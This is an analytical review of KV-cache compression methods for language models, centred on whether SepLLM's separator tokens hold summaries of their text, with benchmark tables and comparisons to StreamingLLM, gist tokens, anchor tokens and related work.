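SepLLM extends the causal mask to hide most distant tokens as well as later ones. Chen and colleagues write the mask as $M_{ij}$, which is 1 if token $i$ can attend to token $j$ and 0 if it can't. The rule for setting it is

$$M_{ij} = 1 \iff j \le i \ \text{ and } \ \big(\, j \le a \ \text{ or } j \text{ is a separator, or } \ i - j \le n \,\big)$$

where $a$ is the number of initial tokens and $n$ is the size of the window. The initial tokens stay because many heads use them as attention sinks. Every head follows the same rule.

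Chen and colleagues illustrate the mask with the text "ABC,DE.FG\n", in which each letter stands for a token and "\n" is a newline. With $a = 1$ and $n = 2$, the first four tokens can attend to everything before them, but the mask blocks each later token from attending to some earlier ones.

| Current token | Can attend to | Can't attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | A, B, C, comma | – |
| D | A, C, comma, D | B |
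| E | A, comma, D, E | B, C |
| Period | A, comma, D, E, period | B, C |
| F | A, comma, E, period, F | B, C, D |
| G | A, comma, period, F, G | B, C, D, E |
| Newline | A, comma, period, F, G, newline | B, C, D, E |

The causal mask allows 55 pairs of tokens in this text, and SepLLM keeps 39 of them. To generate the token after the newline, the model needs only five of the ten cached tokens: A, the comma, the period, G and the newline.

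The main experiments used a window of 256 tokens. A comma could therefore take in information directly from the previous 256 tokens, which usually cover many clauses besides the one it ends.

### Results on math problems and exam questions

GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, which the model solves step by step. Chen and colleagues put eight worked examples before each problem, and five examples before each MMLU question. They compared SepLLM with other ways of shrinking the cache. StreamingLLM, the method of Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O also keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV keeps the tokens that get the most attention from the end of the prompt, and PyramidKV gives more of the cache to the lower layers. FixLLM is a control that keeps distant tokens at fixed intervals instead of separators.

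| Method | GSM8K | Cache used | MMLU | Cache used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 77.79 | 100% | 65.72 | 100% |
| SepLLM, window of 256 | 77.18 | 47.36% | 64.68 | 44.61% |
| StreamingLLM, window of 380 | 70.89 | 47.54% | 63.39 | 52.50% |
| StreamingLLM, window of 256 | 69.67 | 26.00% | 62.10 | 37.73% |
| FixLLM, every 4th token | 72.71 | 49.08% | 62.91 | 53.32% |
| FixLLM, every 5th token | 70.43 | 45.64% | 62.33 | 50.20% |
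| H2O | 76.27 | 47.54% | – | – |
| SnapKV | 76.50 | 47.54% | – | – |
| PyramidKV | 75.82 | 47.54% | – | – |

The standard GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Chance could explain SepLLM's loss of 0.6 points and its lead over H2O, SnapKV and PyramidKV, but not its lead of about six points over StreamingLLM at the same cache size.

The most informative comparison is with StreamingLLM at a window of 256, which differs from SepLLM only in discarding the distant separators. On GSM8K, StreamingLLM scores 8.1 points below full attention and SepLLM scores 0.6 points below, so the separators recover more than 90% of what the distant text contributes. On MMLU, they recover 2.6 of 3.6 points, or about 71%. Nearly all of SepLLM's loss on MMLU is in the humanities, where it scored 57.66 against 60.49 for full attention. These subjects include law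 and history, whose questions can contain long passages.

(The StreamingLLM scores on GSM8K appear twice in the paper, with differences of up to a point. The second table also puts the cache use for the smaller window at 31.92%, which fits the other rows better than 26%.)

### Would other tokens do as well?

FixLLM keeps distant tokens at regular intervals, which doesn't seem to be enough to preserve the gist of a text. Keeping every fifth token did no better than giving StreamingLLM a wider window, and keeping every fourth gained only about two points. Keeping separators worked much better with a similar number of tokens.

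This control shows that separators are good tokens to keep, but not why. The tokens that FixLLM keeps are mostly ordinary words, often from the middle of a phrase. Keeping the first word after each separator would be a closer test, because that word can also attend to the whole preceding clause. If keeping that word worked as well as keeping the separator, position would matter more than punctuation.

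Chen and colleagues also varied which kinds of separator the model kept.

| Separators kept | Cache used | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nine kinds | 47.36% | 77.18 |
| Four kinds | 37.92% | 76.68 |
| Two kinds | 36.44% | 70.66 |
| None (StreamingLLM) | 31.92% | 68.84 |

Keeping four kinds of separator instead of two raised the score by six points and cache use by only 1.5 percentage points. StreamingLLM's 383 tokens were 47.54% of the full cache, so the texts averaged about 800 tokens, and the 1.5-point increase in cache use was about 12 tokens. The remaining five kinds, which include newlines and tabs, added about 75 tokens but raised the score by only half a point.

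A dozen punctuation marks might hold most of what a model needs from several hundred words if it needs only a rough idea of the worked examples. Otherwise, this would be surprising. But some of these marks might also be attention sinks, which a model can need regardless of what information they hold.

### Does a good score mean that the separators hold the content?

Chen and colleagues conclude that separators contain the information in their segments. For GSM8K, however, most of the facts a model needs are in the current problem, which usually fits in the window. The problem about Natalia's clips and its full solution total well under 256 tokens, so the model can read "48" directly while it works out the answer. The distant separators mostly belong to the earlier examples, whose numbers are irrelevant to the current problem.

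The examples are also repetitive, since they all show the model how to set out a solution, and one or two of them usually remain at least partly in the window. Keeping the colons and newlines of the others might help preserve the layout without their content. Results under a stricter scoring rule, which also requires the expected answer format, somewhat support this explanation. SepLLM still scores 77.18 under that rule, while H2O falls to 75.06, SnapKV to 73.62 and PyramidKV to 72.02. The other methods seem to lose some of both the format and the ability to solve the problem.

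Examples do matter for this kind of task. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) found that tasks that gain more from worked examples and step-by-step reasoning also lose more performance when the cache shrinks, with arithmetic among the most sensitive. But a model can benefit from an example without retaining its details. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) distinguishes tasks where partial cues may be enough to recover the answer from tasks where the model needs specific evidence from the text. GSM8K with a window of 256 looks more like the first kind, at least with respect to the distant text.

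Information can also travel through the window without passing through separators. In the "ABC,DE.FG\n" example, information from B can reach G in two layers through the comma. It can also reach G in five layers through C, D, E and F, because each of these can attend to the one before it. With a window of 256 tokens, information could cross an 800-token text in about four of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. This route helps explain why StreamingLLM performs as well as it does. It can't explain SepLLM's advantage over StreamingLLM, because both methods have it.

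That leaves the possibility that distant separators help mainly as sinks. In another baseline, Chen and colleagues limited 20 of the 32 heads in each layer to a window of 80 tokens and left the other 12 with full attention. The MMLU score fell to 23.76, about what guessing among four options would give. Missing information probably didn't cause the drop, since 12 heads could still read every word. If the restricted heads also lost access to the first tokens, this may be the same collapse that Xiao and colleagues found.

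One could test these explanations by replacing the distant separators' value vectors with averages over many prompts, keeping their keys unchanged so that heads still attended to them. If the GSM8K score stayed near 77, the separators would be acting as attention sinks or supplying general layout information. A fall to about 70 would mean the model was using something specific to the text.

### Finding a planted sentence

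The needle-in-a-haystack test hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. This should be a much better test of storage, because the answer is outside the window and the model can't guess it from the format. Chen and colleagues report that SepLLM finds the sentence in most cases, even though its words are no longer in the cache.

The experiment's settings undermine that conclusion. The test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct used a window of 2,048 tokens and kept full attention in the first two and last two layers, where the model could attend directly to the words of the planted sentence. The separators may have helped it find the sentence, but it didn't have to recover the words from them. There is no StreamingLLM result for this model with full attention in the same four layers, so the effect of adding the separators is unknown.

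The other version of the test does include StreamingLLM, but it used Pythia-160M models trained with each method's mask. The SepLLM model had full attention in its first and last layers, and the description of the StreamingLLM model doesn't indicate that it did, so those two layers could account for the difference between them. A fair test on a model not trained with the mask would apply the mask in every layer and compare runs with and without the separators that follow the planted sentence.

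### Streaming with four caches

In a very long text, even the separators eventually take up too much memory. For this case, Chen and colleagues divide the cache into four parts:

- The initial cache holds the first $a$ tokens.
- The separator cache holds up to $s$ older separators.
- The local window holds the latest $w$ tokens.
- The past window holds tokens that have just left the local window.

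The past window fills until the whole cache reaches its capacity $c$. The model then moves the separators from the past window to the separator cache and discards the other tokens in the window. The emptied window then starts to fill again.

Take $a = 4$, $s = 64$, $w = 256$ and $c = 800$. Once the separator cache is full, the total just after each clearance is $4 + 64 + 256 = 324$ tokens. It grows steadily to 800 and drops back to 324, so the average is

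$$\frac{(a + s + w) + c}{2} = \frac{324 + 800}{2} = 562$$

StreamingLLM with the same capacity always holds 800 tokens once its cache is full. Chen and colleagues compared how well models predict the text of long books with each method, measured by perplexity (lower is better).

| Model and length | Capacity | Full attention | StreamingLLM | SepLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 20,000 tokens | 800 | 302.6 | 31.5 | 28.3 |
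| Llama-3-8B, 64,000 tokens | 800 | 1,090.8 | 37.9 | 33.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 64,000 tokens | 800 | 1,037.6 | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3, 4 million tokens | 324 | – | 36.1 | 33.9 |

The full-attention scores are so bad because the models are running far beyond their training lengths, 8,192 tokens for Llama-3-8B and 2,048 for Pythia. Both streaming methods avoid the problem by numbering positions within the cache, so no position number exceeds the cache size. Beating full attention here doesn't show that a short cache preserves the text well. A better baseline would be full attention over the latest 8,000 tokens.

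The comparison with StreamingLLM is fairer. In the last row, SepLLM keeps 64 to 96 fewer recent tokens to make room for 64 separators, and perplexity falls by 6%. Most of that improvement comes from the first 32 separators, which lower perplexity from 36.1 to 34.5. These older separators therefore help Llama-3 predict text more than the recent tokens they replace.

The experiment shows that the model can keep running for 4 million tokens, but not that it retains information from all of them, because at most 64 separators remain at any time. If one token in ten were a separator, those 64 would cover only about 640 tokens of text before the window, and everything earlier would be gone.

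The benefit also varies by model and text. In Pythia-6.9B, SepLLM lowered perplexity only from 15.9 to 15.8, even though this model made substantial use of punctuation in the party stories. Both results can be right, because perplexity averages over all tokens, and most of them don't depend on a person's attitude several sentences earlier. On Wikipedia text with a capacity of 800, StreamingLLM had slightly lower perplexity at 5,000 tokens (11.96 against 12.09), and SepLLM had slightly lower perplexity at 20,000 (8.62 against 8.72).

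### Does every head need the punctuation?

SepLLM keeps the same separators for every head, but heads differ in what they attend to. FastGen, an earlier method by Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Tells You What to Discard*, chooses a rule for each head after the model has processed the prompt. The cheapest rule keeps only special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text. The next adds punctuation, and further rules add the most attended tokens and then the most recent ones. The last resort is to keep everything. For each head, FastGen picks

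$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \ \mathrm{memory}(C) \quad \text{such that} \quad \left| A - \mathrm{softmax}(Q K_C^\top) \right| \le 1 - T$$

Here $A$ is the head's original attention map, $K_C$ contains the keys that rule $C$ keeps, and $T$ is the share of the map that the rule must recover.

In the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, most heads in the middle layers put over 95% of their attention on special tokens, so they needed no punctuation. Some other heads attended mainly to punctuation and nearby tokens. Ge and colleagues then removed each rule in turn, with $T$ at 98%, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the compressed model's answers to the full model's. A rate of 50% would mean no loss.

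| Rules available | Cache removed | Preferred to full model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.04% | 49.75% |
| No punctuation | 34.23% | 49.56% |
| No special tokens | 31.16% | 47.64% |
| No recent tokens | 30.18% | 49.06% |
| No most attended tokens | 21.26% | 46.08% |

FastGen's punctuation rule saves a little memory and makes no noticeable difference to quality. This doesn't show that models can do without punctuation, because when the rule is removed, a head can switch to one that uses more memory and may keep the same marks for another reason. Each rule is also evaluated by how well it preserves the attention weights, which aren't enough to tell a sink from a summary.

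*Cache What Lasts* (2025), however, describes TRIM-KV, a policy that learns which tokens to keep, and it gives whitespace and punctuation low scores and discards them early. Some heads tend to keep numbers and operators, or the problem description. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) tested TRIM-KV on Qwen3-4B using RULER, a set of long-text tasks that includes finding planted facts. With half the cache, TRIM-KV averaged 86.38, compared with 92.41 for the full cache and 54.24 for SnapKV.

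This is evidence against separators generally being the best tokens to keep. Separators could still hold some information, but a model that keeps the important words may not need a second copy of it. The policy's score on one of the hardest retrieval tasks also fell from 99.8 to 42.4. A direct comparison would require running SepLLM on the same model and tasks.

### Finding boundaries without punctuation

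GraceKV, a method that Tian, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place*, developed, also divides a text into segments, but it finds the boundaries in the model's hidden states. It treats the states at successive tokens as points on a path and looks for sharp turns. If $\bar h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, scaled to length 1, the turn at that token is

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \cos\!\big(\bar h_i - \mu_{i,-},\ \mu_{i,+} - \bar h_i\big)$$

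where $\mu_{i,-}$ is the average of the states just before and at the token, and $\mu_{i,+}$ is the average of those just after it. The value is 0 if the path continues in the same direction and 2 if it reverses. GraceKV combines this measure over several layers and window sizes and adds a small bonus for surprising tokens. It then divides the text into segments of 16 to 128 tokens.

GraceKV gives punctuation no bonus. Tian and colleagues argue that punctuation depends on the format of the text and doesn't directly indicate a change in the model's representation. GraceKV also doesn't rely on the model having stored a summary anywhere. It creates its own by averaging the keys and values in a segment, and it replaces the average with finer pieces or the original tokens where this seems worth the memory.

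Tian and colleagues tested the boundaries by replacing them with uniform 64-token segments and no longer using the turns to divide segments further. At an eightfold reduction in cache size, summarization scores fell by 0.27 from 14.51 in Qwen2.5-7B, and by 0.70 from 15.51 in Llama-3.1-8B. At a 64-fold reduction, both fell by less than 0.2. Good boundaries help a little, but this experiment doesn't compare them with punctuation. The two kinds of boundary could overlap, since He and colleagues found larger changes in hidden states after the ends of sentences. Counting how many of GraceKV's boundaries fall at separators would show how different the methods are.

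### Exact details are the hardest to keep

Tian and colleagues tested GraceKV and several older methods on RULER with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RULER's retrieval tasks require finding specific facts, while its aggregation tasks require information from many parts of the text.

| Method | Retrieval, 4K cache | Retrieval, 512 cache | Aggregation, 4K cache | Aggregation, 512 cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
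| StreamingLLM | 22.50 | 2.75 | 81.33 | 52.67 |
| H2O | 8.75 | 0.00 | 82.00 | 72.00 |
| SnapKV | 87.00 | 75.00 | 72.67 | 60.00 |
| GraceKV | 87.25 | 76.50 | 82.33 | 65.00 |
| Full cache | 87.00 | 87.00 | 84.67 | 84.67 |

H2O scored within a point of SepLLM on GSM8K but almost completely fails at retrieval. The two tests used different models and texts, but the contrast shows that a good GSM8K score is weak evidence that a method can recall details. The retrieval comparison didn't include SepLLM, so SepLLM could do better or worse than H2O.

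StreamingLLM's results on planted facts suggest that a model rarely keeps a copy of such a fact in the tokens that remain. In *Value-Guided KV Compression for LLMs via Approximated CUR Decomposition* (2025), StreamingLLM scored 68.2% when it kept 70% of the cache and 10.1% when it kept 10%. The scores are close to the share kept, so the model apparently found a fact only when its words were still in the cache. But StreamingLLM also discards the separators just after a distant fact, which are the ones most likely to hold a copy of it.

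Partial information can be worse than none, because the model may invent the rest. *SABlock* (2025) describes a model that keeps the country code of a phone number and makes up the remaining digits. A separator that held only the gist of a sentence could cause the same kind of error. The patching experiments found sentiment, truth values and some simple facts at punctuation marks, none of which requires storing anything as long as a phone number.

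SnapKV and GraceKV do well in the table partly because they use the question to decide what to keep. This doesn't work when the question comes later. *PACE* (2026) tested coding sessions in which the model had to use definitions from much earlier, after working on unrelated steps. SnapKV passed 2 of 75 checks, and H2O passed 30. With SnapKV, the model wrote well-formed code with invented names, because SnapKV had discarded the definitions before the steps that required them. H2O kept some of the definitions but lost details such as the rounding mode.

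Shrinking the cache too far can make a model fail even on a single prompt. In *PAGE*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) found that SnapKV's accuracy in Mistral-7B fell from 99% to 0% on a retrieval task with several similar facts as the cache shrank. Their method uses the attention in different layers to predict whether a text is safe to compress, and keeps the full cache if not. With this check, accuracy stayed at 89%.

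SepLLM's rule doesn't depend on the question, which should be an advantage in long sessions. But the separators would then have to hold every detail anyone might ask about later. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested this in an untrained model with the mask applied in every layer.

A safer way to use punctuation is to help the model find the right words without deleting them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models*, divide the text into blocks of 16 tokens. They represent each block by a weighted combination of two averages, one over all its keys and one over the keys of its punctuation marks:

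$$M(B_t) = \lambda M_0(B_t) + (1 - \lambda) M_p(B_t)$$

The model compares its query with these representatives, selects the best $K$ blocks and attends to all the original tokens in them. It also always attends to the start of the text and the most recent tokens. Qiu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, without retraining, by having it retrieve a fact planted in 4,000 tokens of text. When the model could select only one block, it scored 83.5, compared with 80.6 for a similar method that doesn't use punctuation. With four blocks, the scores were 98.4 and 97.0, and with 16 they were 99.8 and 100. All the words stay in the cache, so the model reads less at each step but doesn't store less.

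## What changes when a model is trained to compress text into boundary tokens?

Without retraining, SepLLM can use only the information an existing model already stores on its separators. Chen and colleagues also applied the mask during training, which pushes the model to store information there. In ordinary training, a token that predicts "nervous" can get John's attitude directly from "hates", so a copy on the comma adds little. If the mask hides "hates", the comma becomes the main source of that information, and training will strengthen the copy.

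The training signal that a comma receives from later tokens is proportional to the attention they give it. When the mask hides most of the distant text, nearly all the attention and training signal that would have gone to that text goes to the separators instead. The same would happen with any tokens the mask left visible.

### SepLLM from scratch

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-160m on about 300 billion tokens, once with each kind of attention. They tested the models on several benchmarks, including LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a short passage) and SciQ (answering science questions).

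| Attention during training | Cache used | Computation | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 100% | 34.83 | 33.28% | 81.5% |
| StreamingLLM, window of 64 | 15% | 70% | 44.03 | 26.74% | 75.8% |
| SepLLM, window of 64 | 25% | 72% | 40.08 | 28.97% | 80.1% |
| The same, full attention in first layer | 32% | 73% | 36.54 | 30.45% | 80.6% |
| The same, full attention in first and last layers | 38% | 74% | 33.41 | 32.80% | 81.2% |
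| SepLLM, window of 128 | 32% | 73% | 30.16 | 33.18% | 82.6% |

With a window of 64, keeping the separators lowers perplexity from 44.03 to 40.08, which closes about 43% of the gap between StreamingLLM and full attention. But it raises cache use by ten percentage points. Widening SepLLM's window to 128 raises cache use by only seven more points and lowers perplexity by almost ten. A StreamingLLM model with a somewhat wider window might therefore do as well as SepLLM with a window of 64. Chen and colleagues didn't train one, so these results don't show that separators are a better use of memory than recent words.

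The model with a window of 128 has a lower perplexity than the one with full attention, although their accuracy is almost identical. This is weak evidence that the model stores information on separators. A LAMBADA passage is only a few sentences long and usually fits in that window, so the mask hides little or nothing during the test. The difference must come mostly from training, and each model was trained only once.

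Full attention in the first layer probably helps because the separators have not yet gathered information from the text, while later tokens can get some directly from distant words. Using full attention in the last layer too brings perplexity slightly below that of the ordinary model. This makes SepLLM more useful in practice but weakens the evidence that separators store information about the text, since two of the model's 12 layers can now attend to all the words.

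With a window of 128, the mask keeps 22% of the token pairs that full attention compares, but total computation falls by only 27% because the MLPs still process every token. Each training step took 1.65 seconds instead of 2.52.

### Adapting a model that already exists

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with the mask on LongAlpaca, a set of long instructions and answers. After 200 steps, the instruction-tuned version scored 77.63 on GSM8K, compared with 77.26 for the original with full attention. The base version took 500 steps and scored 55.95, compared with 54.44. Both fine-tuned versions used about 47% of the cache.

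These scores don't show much of an effect from training. The instruction-tuned model already scored 77.18 with the mask and no fine-tuning, so the 200 steps of training added less than half a point, well within the margin of error. GSM8K is also still a poor test of storage. Chen and colleagues don't give the base model's score with the mask before fine-tuning, and they didn't fine-tune either model on LongAlpaca with full attention, which would have shown whether the data alone improved the scores.

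The researchers also took a checkpoint from about two-thirds of the way through Pythia-1.4B's original training and continued training it with the mask. A wider window and a higher learning rate both made the loss fall faster, but the researchers published only loss curves for this model.

### Is a period as good as a token made for the purpose?

In *Anchor-based Large Language Models*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a stricter mask with no window across sentences. An ordinary token can attend only to its own sentence and to the "anchor" token at the end of each earlier sentence. An anchor can attend only to its own sentence, so it can't pass on information from earlier ones.

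Two versions of Llama2-7B were trained on about a billion tokens. One used the punctuation at the end of each sentence as the anchor, and the other used a new token added there. The table gives average accuracy on eight question-answering benchmarks, with and without five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | No examples | Examples, full attention | Examples, anchors only | Cache removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
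| Original Llama2-7B | 65.8% | 69.1% | 52.1% | – |
| Trained with punctuation | 64.6% | 67.8% | 65.6% | 90% |
| Trained with an added token | 65.1% | 68.5% | 67.5% | 99% |

Measured against full attention in the same model, compression costs 2.2 points with punctuation and 1.0 with the added token. But the models do fairly well with no examples at all, so these losses should be compared with what the examples contribute. With the added token, the examples raise accuracy by 3.4 points when the model can read them in full and by 2.4 when it can read only the anchors. About 70% of the benefit survives, even though only five anchors remain from examples that average 334 tokens. With punctuation, the examples are worth 3.2 points in full and 1.0 when compressed, so only about 30% survives. (That average includes one benchmark where the punctuation version discarded nothing.)

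A period's representation also serves other purposes, such as predicting how the next sentence will begin, which may leave less room for a summary. The comparison isn't exact, however, because the added token came once after each example, while the punctuation version kept an average of 32 tokens. The larger number of anchors didn't help, perhaps because each had access to less text.

Pang and colleagues also tried moving the added anchor token. Average accuracy fell to 57.6% when they placed it every ten tokens and to 57.8% when they placed it at random with the same frequency. They conclude that anchors belong at meaningful boundaries. But they had trained the model with anchors at the ends of sentences, not in these other positions, and the new placements also divided the text into much shorter pieces. Training a separate model for each arrangement would be a fairer test.

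In code, the newline is a natural candidate for an anchor. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor Attention, Small Cache*, found that, excluding attention sinks, the newline was the most attended token in 78.2% of cases in CodeLlama-7B. They still added a new token after each newline, arguing that newlines alone would lose the remaining 21.8%. But that figure measures how often another token received the most attention, not how much information the newlines held, so it doesn't show that newlines would have been inadequate. They didn't test a model trained to use the newlines themselves as anchors.

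AnchorCoder hides the code between anchors in most layers and leaves full attention in the others. After training on 150 million tokens with this method, CodeLlama-7B solved 31.7% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval with 30% of the cache, and 27.4% with 15%. The ordinary model solved 31.1%. StreamingLLM solved 6.1% with 30% of the cache, but without training the model to adapt to the missing text. In a fairer comparison, a small model trained from scratch had a perplexity on code of 4.38 with anchors at 30% of the cache and 4.32 with full attention.

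### How much can an added token hold?

*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) introduced the idea of adding a token and hiding the text before it. During fine-tuning, a mask let the model's answer attend to a few "gist" tokens but not to the instruction before them. The model could then store the gist tokens and discard the instruction, which compressed prompts by up to 26 times with little loss in answer quality.

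In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025) found that performance on longer texts dropped considerably even at low compression, and that simply averaging groups of activations consistently worked better. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention* (2024) tried to reconstruct the original text from gist tokens and traced the loss to the gist representations themselves, which don't store some of the content in a recoverable form.

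In *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025) inserted one to eight gist tokens after each period, question mark or exclamation mark and trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 4 billion tokens. Each gist token can attend to its own sentence and to all earlier gist tokens. Later sentences can attend to the gist tokens but not to the words or punctuation of earlier sentences.

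| Gist tokens per sentence | ARC | HellaSwag | Exact recall | Learning from examples | Questions on long texts | Citing sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, full attention | 59.2 | 70.9 | 100 | 68.2 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 49.8 | 63.6 | 1 | 28.2 | 36.5 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 66.6 | 30 | 67.4 | 31.8 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 68.1 | 90 | 69.6 | 32.0 | 20.4 |
| 8 | 55.2 | 67.9 | 95 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 22.4 |

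Exact recall rises from 1% with one gist token per sentence to 90% with four. Using four compresses long texts about sixfold. After this amount of training, one token per sentence is evidently too few to preserve details, although using only one hardly affects the score for questions on long texts. This fits the idea that a single position can hold the general meaning of a sentence more easily than a specific fact from it.

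Tarasov and colleagues describe the losses as insignificant, but the score on ARC, a set of science questions, falls by four to nine points. Some of this drop could come from the additional training rather than the compression, since they didn't train a full-attention model on the same data. The long-text scores are also imprecise because each task has only 100 samples.

The rule for inserting gist tokens relies on correct punctuation, so the model does too. In one test, the prompt listed questions with numbered labels but had no periods after the labels. This made the model compress each label with the next question instead of its own. Adding the periods nearly doubled the score.

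### One vector per sentence

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) introduces Thought Gestalt, a model built around sentence summaries from the start. It processes one sentence at a time. When it reaches a special end-of-sentence token, it takes that token's vector from layer 7 of 12, applies a linear map and stores the result in a separate memory. When processing later sentences, the model can access only the stored vectors of up to 40 previous sentences, not their words. The memory holds one vector for every 25 tokens of text on average.

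Compression did not raise this model's perplexity. After training on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text, it had a test perplexity of 23.2, compared with 24.0 for a GPT-2 model of the same size with direct access to up to 1,024 tokens. Adding markers for the start and end of each sentence lowered GPT-2's perplexity to 23.7, so part of the advantage comes from having sentence boundaries marked. When repeating a sentence word for word, the model assigned lower probability to the words than GPT-2 did, as expected if the summary loses some of the wording.

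A mask like the one for gist tokens let a second GPT-2 model read earlier sentences only through their end-of-sentence tokens. Its perplexity was 31.9, far worse than that of either other model. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland attribute this to the lower layers, because each GPT-2 layer reads the end-of-sentence token as it is at that layer, and in the first few layers the token holds little information about its sentence. The Thought Gestalt model finishes a sentence's summary before the next sentence begins, so even the first layer that reads from memory gets the complete summary. This explanation also fits SepLLM's improvement when its first layer uses full attention.

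The result is hard to reconcile with one from Pang and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. Their model with punctuation as the anchor had a perplexity of 32.81, better than the 36.57 of an ordinary transformer. Overfitting might explain this. Models with 18 layers and 4,096 dimensions would normally have about 3.6 billion parameters, far too many for a collection of roughly 100 million words, although Pang and colleagues describe theirs as compact. A mask that hides most of the text could then help by making the text harder to memorize.

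Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also tested how much the summaries depend on training signals from later sentences. When they blocked gradients from those sentences from reaching the stored vectors, perplexity rose from 29.8 to 35.0 in models trained on 30 million tokens. Training a model to predict the current sentence is therefore not enough to produce equally good summaries. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-2 kept 94% of the benefit of context without such gradients, but it could still read every earlier word, so it needed summaries much less.

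### Using boundary tokens to find text

A boundary token can also serve as an index entry for text that stays in memory. In *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers*, Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) added a "landmark" token to each block of text and trained the model to use these tokens to choose which blocks to read. The model then retrieves the original tokens of the chosen blocks, so a landmark needs to hold only enough information to show whether its block is relevant. After fine-tuning with this method, LLaMA 7B could handle more than 32,000 tokens.

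*Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens* (2026) uses gist tokens for the same purpose. The model scores chunks by their gist tokens and restores the full text of the highest-scoring ones. In the paper's experiments, keeping the other chunks' gist tokens as compact substitutes worked less well than using the same number of tokens for more of the original text.

The punctuation-aware method of Qiu and colleagues needs no added token, because it gives extra weight to a block's punctuation keys when it scores the block. If a block has no punctuation, the method uses the plain average of all its keys, as the baseline, InfLLM v2, does for every block.

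Without retraining, the punctuation gave Qwen3-8B a small advantage at finding a planted fact in 32,000 tokens. When the model could select one block, it scored 68.0 with punctuation and 64.6 without. With four blocks, it scored 99.0 and 98.0. Qiu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-0.6B with each method. On texts of 4,000 tokens, with two blocks selected in both training and testing, it scored 95.0 with punctuation and 89.6 with InfLLM v2, the method without it. Before this training, the same model had scored 96.4 and 94.0. Training lowered both scores, and the gap widened because the InfLLM v2 score fell more.

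On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, the trained model averaged 28.13 with punctuation, 27.40 with InfLLM v2 and 27.86 with full attention. Across 15 general benchmarks, after training on 100 billion tokens with four blocks selected, the averages were 48.81 with punctuation, 48.52 with InfLLM v2 and 48.96 with full attention. Qiu and colleagues also present a score of 49.24 as better than full attention, but the model that achieved it was trained with their method and used full attention in the test.

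These small gains could occur even if a comma's key doesn't summarize its clause. An average over one or two tokens is less blurred than an average over 16, so the key of any single token might help. Mixing in the key of each block's first word instead would test this. Qiu and colleagues think that some punctuation marks add noise and that a selected subset would work better.

### Compression that ignores punctuation

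Models can also learn to compress text at points unrelated to its structure. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) inserts summary tokens into DNA sequences, which have no commas or sentences. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, with a mask that makes the model rely on the summary tokens for distant parts of the sequence.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model that uses learned weights to merge the cached entries of a fixed number of tokens into one. Some layers then select the most relevant merged entries, while others compress much more heavily. The weights could be larger for punctuation if that helped, so measuring them would be a good way to find out whether a model gives separators more weight when nothing in its design requires it.

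In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) used a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model to turn every 4, 8 or 16 tokens of text into one vector. A 4-billion-parameter model then reads these vectors instead of the text. The researchers trained each version on nearly 400 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as Tarasov and colleagues used.

Before that, they trained many smaller versions to compare designs. Averaging the vectors in each block worked as well as or better than collecting the information on a designated token. Increasing the compressing model's context window from 16 tokens to 256 also gave a large improvement, and increasing it to 1,024 gave a smaller one. Dividing text into fixed blocks may therefore do little harm when the compressing model has already processed the rest of the sentence.

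At 16-fold compression, the model scored 66.25% on questions about long medical records, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model without compression scored 32.75% and took over four times as long to produce its first token. Li and colleagues also had the model compress its own reasoning as it solved math problems, turning every 512 older tokens into 32 vectors. Accuracy on the MATH test set fell from 92.46% to 90.52%, and the longest context shrank from 32,768 positions to 4,135. Compression still hurt the model's recall of exact details. On tasks with planted facts, the model did much better when it could retrieve the original text of a compressed segment.

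Sentence boundaries mattered in the Thought Gestalt model. When Borazjanizadeh and McClelland replaced sentences with fixed spans of 25, 50 or 75 tokens, perplexity rose from 23.2 to between 24.2 and 24.7. But a fixed span can start in the middle of a sentence, and the model can then access the earlier part of that sentence only through a summary. Some of the increase could come from losing those nearby words rather than from the span being harder to summarize. Li and colleagues avoid most of this problem with their larger window.

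### Does success after training reveal an existing habit?

Training can make a model store a summary on almost any token. The anchor token that Pang and colleagues added didn't exist before they trained Llama2-7B, and DNA has no punctuation for a model to have learned from. If a period holds useful content after similar training, then periods can store such content, but the training may have created that ability. Before that training, the model might have stored only sentiment on the period, or nothing that later tokens used.

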